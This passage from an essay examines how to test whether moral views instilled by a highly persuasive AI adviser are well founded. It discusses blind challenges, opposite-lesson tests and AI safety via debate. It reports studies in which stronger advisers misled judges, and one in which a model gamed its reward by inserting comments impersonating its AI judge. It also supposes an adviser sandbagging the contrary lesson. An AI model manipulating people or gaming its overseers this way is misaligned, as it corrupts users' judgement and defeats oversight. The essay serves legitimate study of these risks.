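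The next step is to challenge everyone who adopted the view, using the same objections for every group. The objections should come from people who oppose the view and have never seen the teaching. Neither the challengers nor the judges should know how anyone was taught. The judges would read transcripts and record whether each person answered the objection, revised the view, set the objection aside for a reason, refused to reconsider or gave up. They should also guess which kind of teaching each person received. If they guess right much more often than chance, perhaps because coached people use the same phrases, the scoring wasn't blind.

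Some of the people who adopted the view should have a neutral conversation instead of a challenge. The follow-ups show that political opinions fade on their own, so without this comparison a researcher who waited a month might attribute that fading to the challenge. Researchers should wait until after the challenge to tell people how they were taught, because the disclosure could itself lead them to abandon the view.

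The results would give a first estimate of how often earned moral updates survive. Suppose that 85% of the openly taught people with supporting records keep the view, compared with 64% of those who adopted it although the records contradicted it. If a quarter of the first group would have changed whatever the records said, and survive at the same 64%, then the survival rate *e* of the earned updates satisfies

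0.85 = 0.75 × *e* + 0.25 × 0.64

which gives *e* = 0.92. This is probably a little too high. People who would have changed anyway still have better evidence to defend themselves with when the records are on their side, so more than 64% of them may survive.

The better the coaching, the more participants the experiment needs. If 90% of earned updates and 67% of coached ones survive, researchers would need about 46 people who have adopted the view in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If coaching raises the second figure to 88%, they would need about 3,800 in each group. Only 40% of participants adopt the view in this example, so researchers would have to recruit 2.5 times as many. A small study could therefore find no difference either because coached updates survive as often as earned ones or because it had too few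 participants to detect the difference.

Such an experiment also raises an ethical problem, because researchers would deliberately give some people a moral view for bad reasons. Costello and colleagues' results suggest, but don't guarantee, that a correction would undo it. Researchers could limit the harm by choosing a question on which participants are undecided and by keeping the teaching short, but a short course can't show what years of coaching would do. Velez and colleagues kept more than 2,500 people in their study for twelve weeks, so researchers could at least compare an hour of coaching with three months of it.

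## When the teacher can out-argue every challenger

Suppose the town does everything right. Critics write their own objections, a public draw decides the order, the challengers come from places the adviser has never taught, and nobody coaches the residents. But the adviser may reply to each challenger, and it argues far better than any person. Each time, the challenger makes a good case, the adviser answers it, and the residents go home more convinced than before. If the adviser can also make them more convinced of a mistaken view this way, their conviction is hardly evidence that the view is right, however honest the adviser is.

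### Persuasion by a well-meaning AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that an AI system could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. His argument starts with image classifiers, which may label ordinary photographs correctly but fail on pictures unlike those they learned from. Someone who searches for their mistakes can find them. For example, a change no person would notice can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon. Dai suspects human moral judgement has the same weakness, because people acquired it in a narrow range of situations and it may make little sense outside them.

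In one of his examples, a game running on a very powerful computer accidentally evolves creatures that seem to have feelings. Is it all right to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures live in another copy of the game? People's intuitions about killing come from dealing with humans and animals, which nobody can save or copy.

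A helpful AI system might put people in such situations faster than their moral thinking could adapt. It might also give them, at their request, moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Ordinary training could teach a system to produce such arguments without anyone intending it. A developer who wants a system to improve at moral philosophy might ask philosophers to grade its arguments, but this rewards whatever convinces philosophers, whether or not it is correct. The developer could penalise the system for convincing judges of provably false claims, but this works only where proofs exist, and the system might learn to stop misleading judges only on those subjects.

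The comparison with classifiers has limits. Classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right, whereas humans have managed to reason about subjects, such as quantum physics, that are far from anything our ancestors met. People can also check their reasoning against instinct. Someone whose grand theory says that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age may feel instinctively that he must not do it, and he should heed that feeling. Dai accepts that instinct and reasoning can be used to check each other, but points out that both can be wrong in the same direction, or that a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. In the town, the adviser has had ten years to shape people's instincts as well as their reasoning.

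### Asking one's own AI for the other side

A resident could defend herself with her own AI system. It could warn her that the adviser's argument was one-sided, or that a different argument would have convinced her of the opposite. Dai replies that if people are easily persuaded by bad arguments on every side, such a warning will always be true, so it won't help her tell good arguments from bad ones. She can't safely read her system's counter-arguments either, if it has optimised them to persuade her. Her friends might stop sending her arguments, for fear that her system would talk her into the opposite view.

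Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more hopeful. He thinks that if a manipulator can predict that a message will change someone's mind for a reason they wouldn't endorse, a defender of similar ability can predict it too and warn them. Dai thinks attack is still easier than defence, because a manipulator only has to check whether the target has adopted the desired view, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from a normal conversation about right and wrong.

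Christiano has also proposed separating deliberation from competition. AI systems would look after people's money and security, so that people could work out what they want without pressure to compete, and encounter new arguments and experiences when they felt ready. In the town, residents might discuss one argument a month among themselves, without the adviser.

People deliberate partly by talking to one another, and a resident may not know whether her neighbour is sincere or repeating something an AI system wrote to persuade her. Small groups who trust one another could still think together, but they might be unable to share their conclusions with anyone else. Shielding people from persuasion can also keep out something they need to know. The writer Christopher Hitchens doubted that waterboarding was torture but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it in 2008. Slower discussion still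 seems worth having because it gives residents time to notice faults in an argument. But if somebody else decides which arguments they are ready for, that person controls which objections they hear.

### Challengers who are too weak or too strong

The town could look for challengers who argue at least as well as the adviser. Much weaker challengers can't expose a faulty view, because they miss the fault or the adviser explains it away. But much stronger ones might talk residents out of a sound view. The figures below are invented and start from a 50% probability that the view is sound.

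| Challengers compared with the adviser | Sound view survives | Faulty view survives | "Sound" after survival | "Sound" after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 98% | 96% | 51% | 33% |
| About equal | 85% | 35% | 71% | 19% |
| Much stronger | 6% | 3% | 67% | 49% |

Nearly every view survives much weaker challengers and fails against much stronger ones, so these results show almost nothing about whether a view is sound. A view that fails against a much weaker challenger is probably faulty, and one that survives a much stronger challenger is more likely to be sound, but with these figures such results occur less than 5% of the time.

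The dilemma arises only if greater ability does more than help challengers find real faults. Otherwise, stronger challengers would always improve the test. Experiments with a single adviser suggest that ability also helps advisers defend wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which AI advisers argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges with human advisers made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

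### The opposite-lesson test

An opposite-lesson test checks whether a teacher this persuasive could have taught the contrary view just as well. The same teacher teaches that view to similar people, with the same time and effort, and equally able opponents then challenge them. If the contrary view survives as well as the original did, survival doesn't show which view is right.

Suppose 88% of people keep the town's view after a challenge, and 86% keep the contrary view if the adviser has taught them that instead. The two views can't both be right, so the adviser can make a wrong view survive at least 86% of the time. Suppose also that the town's view would survive about that often if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.88/0.86, so survival raises the probability that the view is right from 50% to only about 51%.

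This doesn't show that the town's view is wrong. A gifted teacher could probably convince one class of six-year-olds that the earth is flat and another, correctly, that it is round.

It also doesn't show that the residents' update was unearned. If the adviser chose its side by weighing the reasons, and would have taught the opposite view if the reasons had favored it, then the residents' view depends on good reasons through the adviser, much as Eleanor's depends on her friend's reliability. The adviser's track record would then be better evidence of whether the update was earned than the residents' answers to visitors.

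Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a similar design on questions with known answers. They generated debates between AI systems about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then had one side use a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a fallacy, choosing the correct side as often as the wrong one. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick.

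The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Only 30% of people correctly identified the side using a trick. Of those, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others.

The town could test its adviser by recruiting sixty people from elsewhere who are undecided about school places, and tossing a coin to decide which view the adviser teaches each of them. With thirty people in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in survival from 88% for the town's view to 55% for the contrary one. Detecting a drop to 78% would take about 220 people in each group. A small test could therefore show that the contrary lesson works much less well, but couldn't establish that both lessons work equally well.

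A large gap would also be hard to interpret. The reasons might favour the town's view, or the volunteers might have found that view more comfortable. The adviser might have deliberately taught the contrary view badly to make its own look robust. Even an honest adviser may find it harder to argue against its own opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that four language models were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured, but another model rated their arguments for the opposite positions as clearer and more relevant.

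There is also an ethical objection, because researchers would be teaching at least one group something false. Volunteers could agree beforehand to hear both lessons in a random order. The order would also be informative, because if people mostly ended up with whichever view they heard last, the reasons for the two views could hardly explain the result. But volunteers who know that their first lesson was chosen at random will be more suspicious than residents who have trusted the adviser for years.

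Some views are too dangerous to teach even briefly. Nobody should try to persuade volunteers that slavery is right, for example, so the test can't be used on some of the questions where a mistake would be worst. Running the test would also give the adviser practice in persuading people of either side.

### Debate between equally capable systems

Another remedy is to have an equally capable AI system argue the other side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

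In theory, the judge can assess a long argument by checking a single step, because if the argument contains a mistake, the other debater can point to the step that fails. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with computer science, where a judge with limited time who works alone can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In a first experiment, two agents competed to convince a simple program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

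Ability seems less dangerous when the contest is fair. Judges become less accurate as a single adviser gets stronger, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an earlier finding that they become more accurate as both debaters get stronger. Stronger debaters may still outmatch the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

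In two recent experiments, debate made human judges more accurate and a single adviser did not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while an adviser who was right half the time reduced it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a false belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in a separate group with a single adviser.

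The debate group had started lower, so the two groups ended closer together than their gains suggest. The debate group still answered more than 40% of the questions wrong, when random guessing would get 50% wrong.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. One model, told to hold a false belief about the topic, fell from 13% to 8% accuracy after debates but rose from 11% to 21% after it heard a single adviser. Another model given the same kind of instruction improved from 4% to 20% after debates. These models may partly have been playing an assigned role, so the results are weak evidence about how people would respond. Still, they suggest that even a fair debate could leave some coached residents more convinced of a mistake.

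Debate can also make it harder for an AI system to learn to fool its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained to solve mathematics problems and rewarded when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy declined after an early peak. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

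The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Human judges have similar weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second.

### Debates about moral questions

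All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether debate had helped. Kenton and colleagues warn that debates about value judgements may go differently, because a judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering.

Carro and colleagues' 2025 study used 145 questions without agreed answers, including moral dilemmas. In one set of debates, each of the four models argued both sides against the others. The AI judge tended to choose the same side of a question whichever model defended it, with an average agreement of 84.5%. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that these debaters could not make either side win at will. But the judge may have just kept its original opinion, which is how Carro and colleagues interpret the result. They could not check whether the side it preferred was right,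 as they could have with a detective story, because the questions had no agreed answers.

Moral disagreements also can't always be narrowed to a step a judge can check. If two systems disagree about how many children lose a school place, a resident can check the council's records. But the systems may agree on the number and still disagree about whether a parent's promise to his daughter matters more. The resident has to decide that using her own sense of what parents owe their children, and the adviser has spent ten years changing that sense. Two copies of the adviser may also share a blind spot, and so might systems from different companies.

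Debate is therefore probably most useful to the town for checking the factual claims behind its moral view. A capable AI advocate would at least ensure that the savers didn't lose the moral argument merely because they were poor speakers.
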